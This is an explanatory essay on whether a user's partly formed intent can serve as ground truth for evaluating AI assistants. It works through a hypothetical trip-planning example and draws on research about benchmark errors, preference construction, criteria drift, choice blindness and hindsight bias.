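# Can a user's still-forming intent serve as ground truth in evaluation?

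## What would it mean to treat a user's intent as ground truth?

Researchers evaluate AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude by scoring their responses, and the obvious standard is what the user wanted. That standard assumes the user wanted something definite when they asked. But people often start with a rough idea of the essay, code, travel plan or advice they want and settle the rest while reading the response. This creates a measurement problem, because the assistant's output helps decide the goal it is scored against.

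Evaluation usually relies on benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. Its example is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that human writers produced for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is exact match. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. A response counts as correct if its final answer is 6, the number of cookies each person gets. That 6 is the ground truth, the reference answer that an evaluation treats as correct and scores outputs against.

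Ground truth of this kind can be wrong. In another problem from Cobbe and colleagues, six people at a party have 36 sodas. Three of them drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five, so 22 are gone and 14 are left. The printed solution mistakenly adds an extra 3 to the number drunk and arrives at 11. Anyone who checks the addition can find the mistake and will make the same correction. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked fifteen benchmarks for such flaws. They replaced wrong reference answers and removed questions that allowed several plausible answers, such as one that asked whether a baby had socks on when nobody could tell from the photograph.

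That clean-up would remove a request like "Help me plan something nice", because its wording doesn't determine a single answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) describes a scale of tasks. At one end are tasks like counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document, where a labeller who disagrees has probably miscounted. At the other end are tasks that people can do only by drawing on their own background, experiences and beliefs, so they can disagree without anyone being wrong. Benchmark builders have mostly chosen tasks near the counting end. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score, and 13.0% used human ratings.

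When labellers disagree for good reasons, researchers commonly take a majority vote, as *Position* (2026) notes. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that the usual practice assumes a single truth and treats the variation around it as noise. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes, for subjective tasks, a statistical model in which each labeller has their own true answer. A similar approach seems natural for requests to an assistant. Ten people would plan ten different nice weekends, but if only one of them made the request, a vote among the other nine would not show what that person had in mind.

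The ground truth then becomes the user's intent, meaning what the user wants from the interaction, including the goal and the requirements a result must meet. A label records a judgment, by the user or someone else, of what the user wanted at a given moment. Web search research already used this idea in 2012, when Sappelli, Verberne and colleagues had searchers label their own queries and called the result ground truth, in *Collection and Analysis of Ground Truth Data for Query Intent*. Having users label their own intent avoids disagreement between outside annotators, but it still requires users to know what they want.

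### Unsaid, changed and unformed goals

A hypothetical user asks an assistant for "a short trip in May". She states a fixed budget of 600 euros but no destination. At turn 3 (a turn is one message from her and one reply), the assistant shows her a hiking plan and a museum plan, and she picks hiking. At turn 6, it shows her the full itinerary, and she drops hiking and asks for a quiet village on the coast.

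At least three different histories could lie behind that conversation.

In one, she had a complete goal from the start, a quiet village by the sea, but did not say so. She picked hiking at turn 3 because it was closer to what she wanted than the other option, though neither fit. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) calls the later disclosure of such a goal a reveal. The paper's example is a person who asks for a good restaurant in New York and adds a turn later that she is vegan. She was already vegan when she first asked, so the second turn only adds to what the assistant knows.

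She might instead have wanted to hike at first and changed her mind after seeing the itinerary. Tack and colleagues call this a revision, as when the restaurant-seeker moves the search from New York to Brooklyn. In this case she really had two goals, one after the other, and a label can handle that if it specifies the turn it applies to. "Hiking" is right for turn 3 but wrong for turn 6, and an assistant that still offers mountain huts after turn 6 has missed the change.

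Or she had settled the month and the money but not what the trip was for, and would have nodded at sea, mountains or museums. This is a still-forming intent, in which some parts are not yet settled, rather than settled but unsaid. Such intents seem to be common. *Conversations in Space* (2026), reviewing earlier research on how people use language models, describes users who formulate, evaluate and refine what they want as they go, and cites work on "intentmaking" which holds that goals emerge through the interaction. Other parts of the intent can already be settled. Her budget was firm at turn 1, so a 900-euro plan would have been wrong then, whatever else was open.

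People who write about changing goals often conflate these histories, and a neat formalism can hide the difference. Tack and colleagues represent an intent as a function the user wants carried out, such as finding a restaurant, plus a list of slots, such as city and cuisine, each holding a value. A separate list records which values the user has revealed. This represents unsaid and changed goals well, but it can't represent a slot that matters to the user when she hasn't chosen a value for it.

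The difference matters in practice as soon as the assistant asks a question, which developers want it to do when a request is unclear. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. It recommends clarifying questions as one guard against such mistakes. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for Claude, also tells the model to ask when there is genuine ambiguity.

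When a user has a goal but hasn't stated it, asking can work because the answer already exists. In an experiment in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), language models try to work out a human's hidden goals in a planning problem by asking questions, such as whether the robot should move all the packages or just some. A second model answers from a list of the true goals that existed before any questions were asked.

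Our traveller with the unformed goal has no such list. If asked at turn 1 "what kind of trip would you like?", she may accurately say that she isn't sure, or she may say "oh, something active" because the question seemed to call for an answer. The second reply is more troublesome for anyone collecting labels, since on the page it looks exactly like a disclosed preference. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from this difference between intents that users have not expressed and intents they have not formed, and trains models to help with the latter.

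A question can still help her. She can answer "What can you spend?" immediately because she has already decided on her budget. Seeing two concrete plans side by side may help her decide the rest when an open question would not, as it did at turn 3. But the question then partly shapes her choice, so it would be inaccurate to record that choice as the goal she had beforehand.

### Reliability and validity

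Nobody can observe a user's intent directly, and the same is true of much of what social scientists measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, discuss socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness, which researchers have to infer from things they can observe, such as incomes and test scores. Researchers can judge any measurement by its reliability and validity. Labels of intent are reliable to the extent that repeated labels, or labels by different people, agree with each other, and valid to the extent that they capture the user's actual intent.

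*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links reliability and validity to two kinds of error. Random error, which scatters repeated measurements, is a failure of reliability, while systematic error, which shifts them all in the same direction, is a failure of validity. Measurements can score well on reliability and still contain systematic error. Suppose a woman who wants to go to the sea asks for "a short trip in May, 600 euros", and five annotators all write down "city break". They agree perfectly even though they have all misread what she wants.

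The opposite pattern, in which her answers change, is harder to interpret. If a researcher asks her what she wants at turns 1, 3 and 6, she might say "something active", "hiking" and "a quiet village". By the usual test of repeatability, the questions seem to be a poor instrument. But Jacobs and Wallach point out that this test assumes the thing being measured has stayed the same. If a tape measure gives different heights for the same person decades apart, the tape may be fine, because most people shrink as they age. Change is to be expected in a goal that somebody is working out over six turns, so a researcher cannot tell from low agreement alone whether the questions were bad or the goal changed.

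Unlike height, a still-forming intent may also have no true value to measure. Jacobs and Wallach write each reading of a ruler as ĥₙ = h + εₙ, the true height plus an error. If the errors are random and unbiased, the average of many readings approaches h. This works only if h exists and is the same for every reading. If a user's goal changes, h differs between turns, and a researcher could handle this by keeping the readings separate. If the goal is unformed, it is unclear whether h existed at turn 1, at least for the destination, and more readings would not help.

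### Helpfulness and intent alignment

Two kinds of claim that developers make about assistants seem to depend on the user's intent. One is that the assistant is helpful. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) defined this, in brief, as clearly attempting to perform the task or answer the question posed, as long as that does no harm. A few months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) deliberately left the word's meaning open and mostly let the crowdworkers who compared responses interpret it as they saw fit.

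Anthropic now describes a helpful response as one that attends to the user's immediate desires, the final goals behind them, and the unstated standards the result should meet, as well as the user's autonomy and wellbeing. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, and someone who asks for a bug fix probably wants the whole program to work. On any of these accounts, an assistant is helpful to the extent that it serves what the user wants, and on the fuller ones, also what is good for her. To score helpfulness, an evaluator therefore needs a label that records what the user wanted.

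The other claim is that the assistant is aligned with its user. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a narrow definition, under which an AI is aligned with the person it works for if it is trying to do what that person wants. He called this intent alignment in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. An assistant that books a mountain hut after turn 3, based on an honest reading of the user's choice, is trying to do what she wants. If she turns out to hate the hut, the assistant has been unhelpful but is no less aligned, because the definition only requires it to try.

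To judge intent alignment, a tester therefore first needs evidence of what the assistant was aiming at, and an assistant that guesses the destination wrong can still be aligned. The tester could in principle establish that aim without knowing the true label for turn 1, but one who sees only the assistant's outputs will be tempted to compare them with a label anyway. The definition also still contains the word "wants", which is easy to apply to a woman who has decided on the coast and much harder to apply to one who has decided only on a budget of 600 euros.

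### Where a label could come from

There are four main ways to get a record of a user's intent. In retrospective self-report, users say after the task what they wanted during it. A researcher can also ask during the task, using short questions or a think-aloud protocol, in which people say what they are thinking as they work. In third-party annotation, another person or a model reads the transcript and labels the intent. Behavioural inference estimates intent from actions such as clicks, edits, follow-up messages or leaving.

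Any of the four would have to supply a label for turn 1 of the May trip. The correct label depends on which of three histories is true, and the transcript is the same in all of them. If she had the village in mind and didn't mention it, the label is "a quiet village on the coast". If she wanted to hike and later changed her mind, it is "hiking". If she had not decided yet, the best candidate is "a short trip in May for 600 euros, destination open".

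The three labels produce different scores. Suppose the assistant answers her first message with a 580-euro plan for a fishing village. The plan is nearly perfect under the first label but fails under the second. Under the third it is acceptable, though no better than an equally cheap hiking plan and arguably worse than a reply that offered two contrasting plans. An evaluator who treats the village as the right answer because she eventually chose it has assumed that her wish at turn 6 already existed at turn 1.

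## Is there a fact about an unformed goal for a label to match?

Suppose the traveller had not decided on a destination when she asked for a short trip in May. An evaluator who labels turn 1 "a quiet village on the coast" could still defend the label by arguing that she was always going to prefer the village and the plans she saw only helped her find that out. Whether this defence works depends on what a preference is before someone expresses it, which psychologists and economists have debated for half a century.

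Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews the argument and opens with a joke about three baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". The first umpire can get a pitch wrong only if it was already a ball or a strike before he called it. Similarly, a label for turn 1 can be wrong about the destination only if there was already a fact about the destination at that turn.

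On the discovery view, the traveller already had a preference at turn 1, in the form of dispositions that the options later revealed. On the construction view, she formed her preference while choosing, so there was none to record at turn 1. On the partial view, some parts of what she wanted were settled at turn 1 and others were not.

### The discovery view

A person can be disposed to choose something she has never considered, just as a sugar cube is soluble before anyone drops it in water. It may already have been true at turn 1 that the traveller would pick a quiet village over a hiking trip if she saw both in enough detail. She couldn't have said so then, because nobody had yet described that option to her. Kim and colleagues make this kind of assumption in DISCOVERLLM.

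Much of ordinary experience fits this view. When people try a food and find they dislike it, it would be odd to say that tasting it created the dislike. If the full itinerary had the traveller setting off at six every morning, she may have dropped hiking at turn 6 because of early starts that would have put her off just as much at turn 1.

Standard economic theory assumes more. As Slovic describes it, a person's preferences are complete, so that for any two options she prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are also transitive, so that if she prefers the sea to the mountains and the mountains to museums, she prefers the sea to museums. Finally, they should come out the same however a researcher asks for them, which economists call procedure invariance. Weight works this way, since the heavier of two stones is the same whether someone compares them on a pan balance or weighs each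 one separately on a sliding scale. If the traveller's dispositions are like weights, then choosing between two plans and saying what she would pay for each should put the plans in the same order.

### The construction view

People often rank options in different orders. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic showed this at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, where they offered people pairs of bets using chips worth 25 cents each. In one pair, the safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both bets earn an average of nine chips per play.

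When people had to choose between the two bets, they picked each about equally often. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and about 88% of the time they priced the long shot higher. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the long shot. So whether most of these people seem to prefer the safer bet or the long shot depends on whether a researcher asks them to choose or to name prices.

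The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result. They listed thirteen possible flaws, including that participants might behave differently around psychologists. The reversals remained after they controlled for these.

Slovic explains the reversals by how people work out their answers. When people price a bet, they seem to start from the amount they could win, because a price is also an amount of money, and adjust it downwards, imprecisely, for the odds. When they choose between bets, they pay more attention to the odds. As this explanation predicts, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when researchers replaced cash with prizes such as a dinner for two. In *The Construction of Preference*, a later collection with the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe people building preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available, even misleading ones.

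In the May trip example, the assistant could have asked the user "hiking or museums?" at turn 3, or it could have asked how much of her 600 euros she would spend on each. She might answer "hiking" to the first question but put more money on museums in the second, perhaps because city hotels and tickets make her think of higher prices. A defender of the discovery view can reply that she had both dispositions at turn 1, but then there is no single right label. The evaluator would have to write down "hiking, if you ask her to choose", and could add another entry for each other way of asking.

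Some evidence points the other way. Slovic reports that two later teams eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Perhaps practice helped those traders find out what they had wanted all along, or perhaps they only learned that inconsistency was penalised and picked an order to stick to. Either way, somebody planning one trip in May gets no such practice. A better reason for caution is that the casino bets were almost exactly matched, so a small influence could change the answer. A traveller who hates mountains will not choose the hiking plan because of how the assistant phrased its question. Slovic also applies the construction view mainly to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar.

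Constructed preferences can also be better or worse founded. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train models on people's choices between responses. It distinguishes preferences that people construct by weighing legitimate considerations from "non-attitudes", where somebody answers without having a preference, and from answers that follow irrelevant features such as the order of the options. If the traveller picks hiking because she spends all week at a desk, she has made up her mind on the spot but for a reason of her own. If she picks it because it came first in the message, her answer reveals very little about her, though the transcript can look the same in both cases.

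### The partial view

At turn 1, the traveller had a month and a budget but no destination. Both views so far treat her intent as a single thing that either existed then or didn't. The philosopher Michael Bratman's theory allows for a partly formed intention, because it treats intentions as elements of partial plans (Bratman 1987). According to a review of his *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, plans typically start out sketchy, the planner has to fill them in when the time comes, and once she adopts a plan she needs a special reason to give it up.

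An unfinished plan can already rule out some options. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, writes that partial plans settle some questions about the future, pose problems about means, and filter the possible solutions. The user with the plan "May, 600 euros" still had to decide where to go, but the budget limited the choices, so a 900-euro plan was already wrong at turn 1.

Bratman's account doesn't fit the May trip perfectly, because the gaps in the plans he describes are mostly about means, such as how to get to an airport for a flight one already intends to take. The traveller has not decided what the trip is for, which is closer to an end. The psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, covers that case. He suggests that people have many goals with no common measure, and that their ranking of options may be incomplete because the calculation needed to complete it is impossible.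 If the traveller cares about rest, exercise and culture, and has no common measure for them, it may be neither true nor false that she prefers the village to the hike. Her open goal still rules out some options, such as three nights in an airport hotel.

Sometimes the planner settles an open part just by choosing. Bratman notes in *Two Faces of Intention* that people sometimes settle on one of several options they find equally attractive. That may be what happened at turn 3. Hiking was no better than museums before she picked it, but afterwards it was her plan, and the assistant was right to work on it. On this reading, she changed her mind at turn 6, and something in the itinerary gave her the reason to.

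Her message at turn 3 could also have meant "let's see what the hiking one looks like". In that case, she still hadn't chosen a destination at turn 5, and she did not change her mind at turn 6. An evaluator who labels turns 3 to 5 "hiking" has assumed that she made a commitment.

### Criteria drift

Developers who build products on language models write down criteria for checking the outputs as part of their job. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine of these practitioners at work and used the term "criteria drift" to describe how grading changed the practitioners' standards.

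The task was to have a model pick out the named entities, such as people and companies, in 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria in plain English, which the participants could edit, delete or add to. The participants then graded outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selected automatic checks that agreed with their grades.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants had a rule that all extracted entities must be proper nouns, and at first they failed every output that broke it. After seeing that the number of proper nouns varied across outputs, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant was unsure whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet had "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you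 see it."

Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs, but find out what their criteria are by grading outputs and explaining what is wrong with the bad ones. Two participants found it useful to grade some outputs before choosing any criteria, but participants who graded first still refined their criteria as they went on. Several realised they needed to change earlier grades. One of the nine participants instead twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with previous grades. Those two labels would improve a reliability score, even though the grader didn't believe them.

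Adding a criterion and loosening one seem to favour different views. Somebody who objects to hashtags on first seeing them may well have been disposed to object already, so the new criterion fits the discovery view. It is harder to believe that two people had always wanted "most" when they had written "all" and graded accordingly. They seem to have adjusted the requirement to what the model could do. We can't tell from the grades alone whether they made a new standard, as on the construction view, or still wanted "all" and were settling for less.

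Shankar and colleagues doubt that the participants' criteria would have settled if the sessions had run for another hour or two. Participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, so a new prompt or model would bring new outputs and further changes. The researchers compare this to courts of law, where criteria never fully settle because new cases keep coming in. They also ask whether it is misleading to speak of a "ground truth" set of labels that evaluators merely need to elicit. They argue that the criteria would keep changing but did not observe this, since sessions lasted 75 minutes at most and participants had little time to go round the loop more than once.

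Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, raise a different doubt. They asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users to write criteria after reading only the prompt, and again after reading three model outputs. Before seeing any output, the dietitians set minimum amounts of protein and limits on added sugar for a breakfast recommendation, but none of their criteria concerned visual formatting or whether the text was easy to understand. After reading the outputs, they wrote an average of 1.4 criteria about formatting and 4.2 about understandability.

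Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is genuine drift and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs people saw. They compare such reactions to overfitting, where a model learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. A dietitian who asks for bullet points after reading a response with bullet points might never have asked for them otherwise. Similarly, if the traveller's itinerary mentioned crowded mountain huts, she may have asked for "quiet" in reaction to it, and a different itinerary might have led her to ask for somewhere warm.

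One part of their experiment supports this worry. Five language models went through the same two stages, and they also wrote new criteria around features already present in the outputs. The models were not planning a breakfast for themselves, so a new criterion after exposure is not by itself evidence of a want that already existed. Unlike the models, the people also added criteria about what was missing or wrong. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after reading an output that recommended them, and she presumably disapproved of both before the study began.

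A much larger dataset suggests that people's standards also change for reasons other than the output they are judging. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. They used only pairs of models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against a mean of 17.1%. It also rose when they tracked the same voter over time. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make people harsher in the next, so the change looks like gradual adjustment to better AI rather than a reaction to the previous comparison.

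What people would accept changed, but their ranking of the models was much steadier. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model of a pair kept winning the same share of the decisive votes. This gives some support to the discovery view, at least for comparisons. But the ranking combines many people's votes, so it can't show whether one traveller's preference between two holidays would last from one turn to the next.

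An accurate label can go out of date. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers fitted a model evaluator to one wave of people's ratings of ideas. The ratings of AI ideas seemed to improve in a second wave, but people also rated an unchanged human idea 0.44 points higher. After the researchers subtracted each person's drift, no reliable gain remained.

Designers of evaluation tools have started to treat drift as normal. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 practitioners use a model to score, for example, essays, job candidates and patients awaiting treatment. These practitioners too worked out their criteria gradually from the outputs, and one wondered, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" Attune, the tool that came out of this study, therefore compares records in pairs, derives criteria from the comparisons,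 and lets the user edit them, rather than asking for criteria at the start.

In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) let people write their own rubric for a piece of writing and gave them feedback on it based on a second rubric, which describes what a good rubric looks like. In experiments on revising texts (48 people) and creating rubrics (36 people), participants found iRULER more helpful and closer to their own judgment than simpler tools. Six more people went through the whole loop of writing, using and refining a rubric.

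These studies find drift in more tasks and suggest that people can improve their criteria with help. They don't show whether people already held the improved criteria or formed them with the tool's help. In either case, a person who had just finished a rubric would probably feel that it matched their judgment.

### Choice blindness

Even after people make a choice, they can fail to notice when it is swapped for another, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of faces, secretly swapped some of the choices, and asked for reasons. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made.

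Wu repeated the trick with the kind of labeling used to train AI assistants. Fifty annotators each read 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. On some trials, the next page showed the chosen response alone and asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, under a heading that identified it as their choice. The annotators noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

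In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The annotator picked the response explaining that people had associated the planet Venus with the devil. The page then displayed the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The annotator praised that response as specific and accurate.

The experiment doesn't show that the annotators had no preferences at all. The texts were unfamiliar, and the annotators had no personal stake in them. Our traveller is planning her own holiday, and she would probably complain if she picked hiking and got a museum itinerary. Familiarity does seem to help people notice changes. Wu cites earlier work on moral and political attitudes, where people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

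Some of the written reasons also reflected the original choice. Language models compared each reason with both responses, and in 34.5% of the swapped trials the reason matched the response the annotator had originally chosen. One annotator praised the detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which appeared only in the response that was no longer on the screen. In another 21% the reason matched the response swapped in, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either ("Good response. I like it"). Wu checked the models' first round of classifications by hand.

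An annotator who did not object to a swap may still have had a preference when choosing. They may have forgotten which response they liked better, or noticed the swap and not reported it. Nine people described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, although they had not objected to any of their own swaps. The page also hid the other response, so annotators could not compare the two.

The finding casts more doubt on the reasons people give. A fluent explanation of a choice is weak evidence that the choice was theirs, and hindsight bias, the tendency to misremember what one expected once the outcome is known, could make later explanations even less reliable. The swaps can also have lasting effects. Wu cites experiments in which people's later choices of faces followed the swapped ones, and in which secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote.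 This supports the construction view, because telling people they had chosen something seems to have helped make them prefer it. An assistant that wrongly recalls at turn 5 that the traveller loves hiking might have a similar influence.

### What each view implies for a label

If the discovery view is right, the only correct label for turn 1 is "a quiet village on the coast", even though nobody, including the traveller, could have written it at the time. Labelling methods then differ in how accurately they identify that goal, and her choice at turn 6 is good evidence of what it was at turn 1. An assistant that opened with a hiking plan got her goal wrong, although it had no way of knowing what the goal was.

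If the construction view is right, there is no correct label for the destination at turn 1, so "village" and "hiking" are equally unfounded. The traveller's eventual choice makes a label correct, but that label depends on how she was asked, since a different question might have produced a different choice. Slovic quotes a proposal that people who survey the public about environmental values should work as architects, helping to build a defensible answer, and not as archaeologists digging one up. An evaluator who accepts this can ask whether the traveller saw a fair range of options before she decided, but it no longer makes sense to ask which destination she wanted beforehand.

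On the partial view, the label for turn 1 is the record that leaves the destination open. It could also list what she would already have refused, such as the airport hotel. A plan can fail by conflicting with what she had settled by turn 1, but a village plan gets no extra credit for matching what she chose at turn 6.

The evidence fits this last view best. The dietitians had firm requirements before they saw any output and added others afterwards. Some of the additions seem to be convictions they already held, and others seem to be reactions to the output. The construction view is convincing when someone is choosing between unfamiliar options of similar appeal, but it would be strange to apply it to a budget the traveller had set before she opened the chat.

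However, an annotator who writes "open" for every gap in the record will miss real failures, because a transcript doesn't show whether the user hasn't settled a part of her goal or just hasn't mentioned it. Tack and colleagues' restaurant-seeker was vegan before she said so. If the label for her first message reads "food: open", an assistant that recommends a steakhouse will be wrongly marked as correct.

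## Can users say afterwards what they wanted?

The restaurant-seeker could correct the label "food: open" in a few words if somebody asked her afterwards. She knows she was already vegan when she typed her first message, which nobody else can tell from the transcript. A survey at the end of a task is also cheap and doesn't interrupt the user.

But a typical survey question, such as "Did the assistant give you what you wanted?", mixes the user's memory of what they wanted at the start with their judgment of how things turned out. The traveller could be delighted with her village on the coast and still have wanted to hike when she opened the chat. If she answers "yes", an evaluator who uses that answer as a label for her intent at turn 1 may only be recording that she liked the result.

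Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, write that knowing how things turned out is useful for current actions and future plans but can lead people into error when they judge the past. A doctor should use today's X-ray, which shows a tumour, to treat the patient, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that another doctor should have seen the tumour in an earlier X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. Similarly, having been to the village helps the traveller judge the trip but may distort her memory of what she wanted before anyone had mentioned a village.

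### Memory for predictions

In early 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate how likely various events were on President Nixon's coming trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao or visiting Lenin's tomb. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates as well as they could. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by Fischhoff, summarises the result, which is hindsight bias in its simplest form. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

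In the first of the 1975 paper's three experiments, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one, a different outcome for each group, so three of those groups read something false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage. Students who were told no outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, and those who were told the British had won put it at 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one the reported outcome seemed more likely to people who had read it. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

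The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Similarly, a traveller who has just booked a quiet village might reread her first message and take the words "a short trip" as a sign of how tired she had been.

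Some of this could be ordinary learning, since readers can infer something about the two armies from a British victory. In the second experiment, Fischhoff therefore told people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. The reported outcome still gained 9.2 points on average, hardly less than before. In the third, people had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and the gain was 8.7 points. So adding "please think back to how you felt at the beginning" to a survey probably wouldn't help much.

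Two meta-analyses suggest that hindsight bias is real but modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an overall effect of r = .17, which they call small. They estimate that the bias would change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on the task and the information, and possibly of nobody. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, took 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and found a mean of d = 0.39, or about two fifths of a standard deviation. An r of .17 converts to a d of about 0.35, so the two results are close. Both teams found that almanac questions, such as the distance from Minneapolis to Chicago, can produce especially large effects. Guilbault and colleagues also found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not report smaller effects.

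Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online replication atlas, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and an average effect of d = 0.60. One failure, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), found no difference in its main comparison among 431 Brazilians and only d = 0.12 when the researchers pooled all the comparisons. The other failure also measured depressive symptoms and describes its result in almost the same words, so the two may share a sample. The 2021 study and the Brazilian one both repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people say what they would have thought. Neither tested whether people can remember what they did think, which is what an after-task survey relies on.

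Scientists often preregister their studies, recording their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see any results, partly to protect themselves from hindsight bias. In *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, Hartmut Blank, Bernstein and colleagues recently found no such protection. Among 351 people presenting posters at conferences, preregistration was almost unrelated to how expected they found their results (r = −.01), as Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*. Blank's team concluded that researchers had overestimated how general the bias is, but the result is also compatible with a bias that affects everyone and that a written record does not remove.

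*Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual memory test for hindsight bias. A person guesses that a piano has 50 keys, learns that it has 88, and later recalls having guessed 80. Most researchers think she can't retrieve the 50 and has to reconstruct it, starting from what she now knows. Learning the answer can also make the original guess harder to retrieve. *Age differences in hindsight bias*, a meta-analysis of nine studies, found this effect to a similar extent in young and older adults. A traveller who had no destination in mind at turn 1 has none to retrieve, so she would have to construct one to answer a survey question about it.

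She could also remember that she hadn't decided. Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009), in *Hindsight bias redefined*, found that participants were well aware afterwards that their earlier judgments had been uncertain, and that their later judgments were in several respects quite accurate. This is encouraging for retrospective self-report, provided the survey lets people say "I didn't know yet". If the form offers only "beach", "mountains" and "city", she can't give the accurate answer.

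All these studies concern beliefs about what would happen or how likely it was. Goals differ from such beliefs, so although it is natural to infer that people misremember their goals in the same way, these studies don't test that.

### Memory for wishes

A few studies come closer, because they recorded what people wanted and later asked them to remember it. According to New University's *Study Challenges Validity of End-of-Life Treatment Decisions* (2008), Peter Ditto, Elizabeth Loftus and their colleagues asked more than 400 people over 65 which life-extending treatments they would want, and asked again a year later. About a third had changed their wishes about treatments such as cardiopulmonary resuscitation. In 75% of those cases, according to a press release on the news site Scoop, people falsely remembered that their original views had matched their new ones. The people who would have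 to decide on their behalf had false memories in 86% of cases. The researchers recommended that living wills have an expiry date.

Nobody had told these people how anything turned out, so their current view seems to have been enough to change their memory. This suggests that a user who changes her mind during a chat could misremember her first goal even if she never sees a final result.

Family planning researchers have the same problem on a larger scale, because surveys often ask mothers afterwards whether they had wanted a pregnancy at the time. *An Assessment of Childbearing Preferences in Northern Malawi* (Machiyama, Baschieri and colleagues, 2015) compared such answers with what married women had said before they conceived. The two answers matched for only 47% of 1,121 births and pregnancies. The later answer agreed 74% of the time when a woman had said beforehand that she wanted another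 child, but 14% of the time when she had said that she wanted no more. Most of the women who had wanted no more children later said that they had wanted the child, either then or at a later time. As a result, the share of unwanted births and pregnancies was 22% by the earlier answers and 4% by the later ones.

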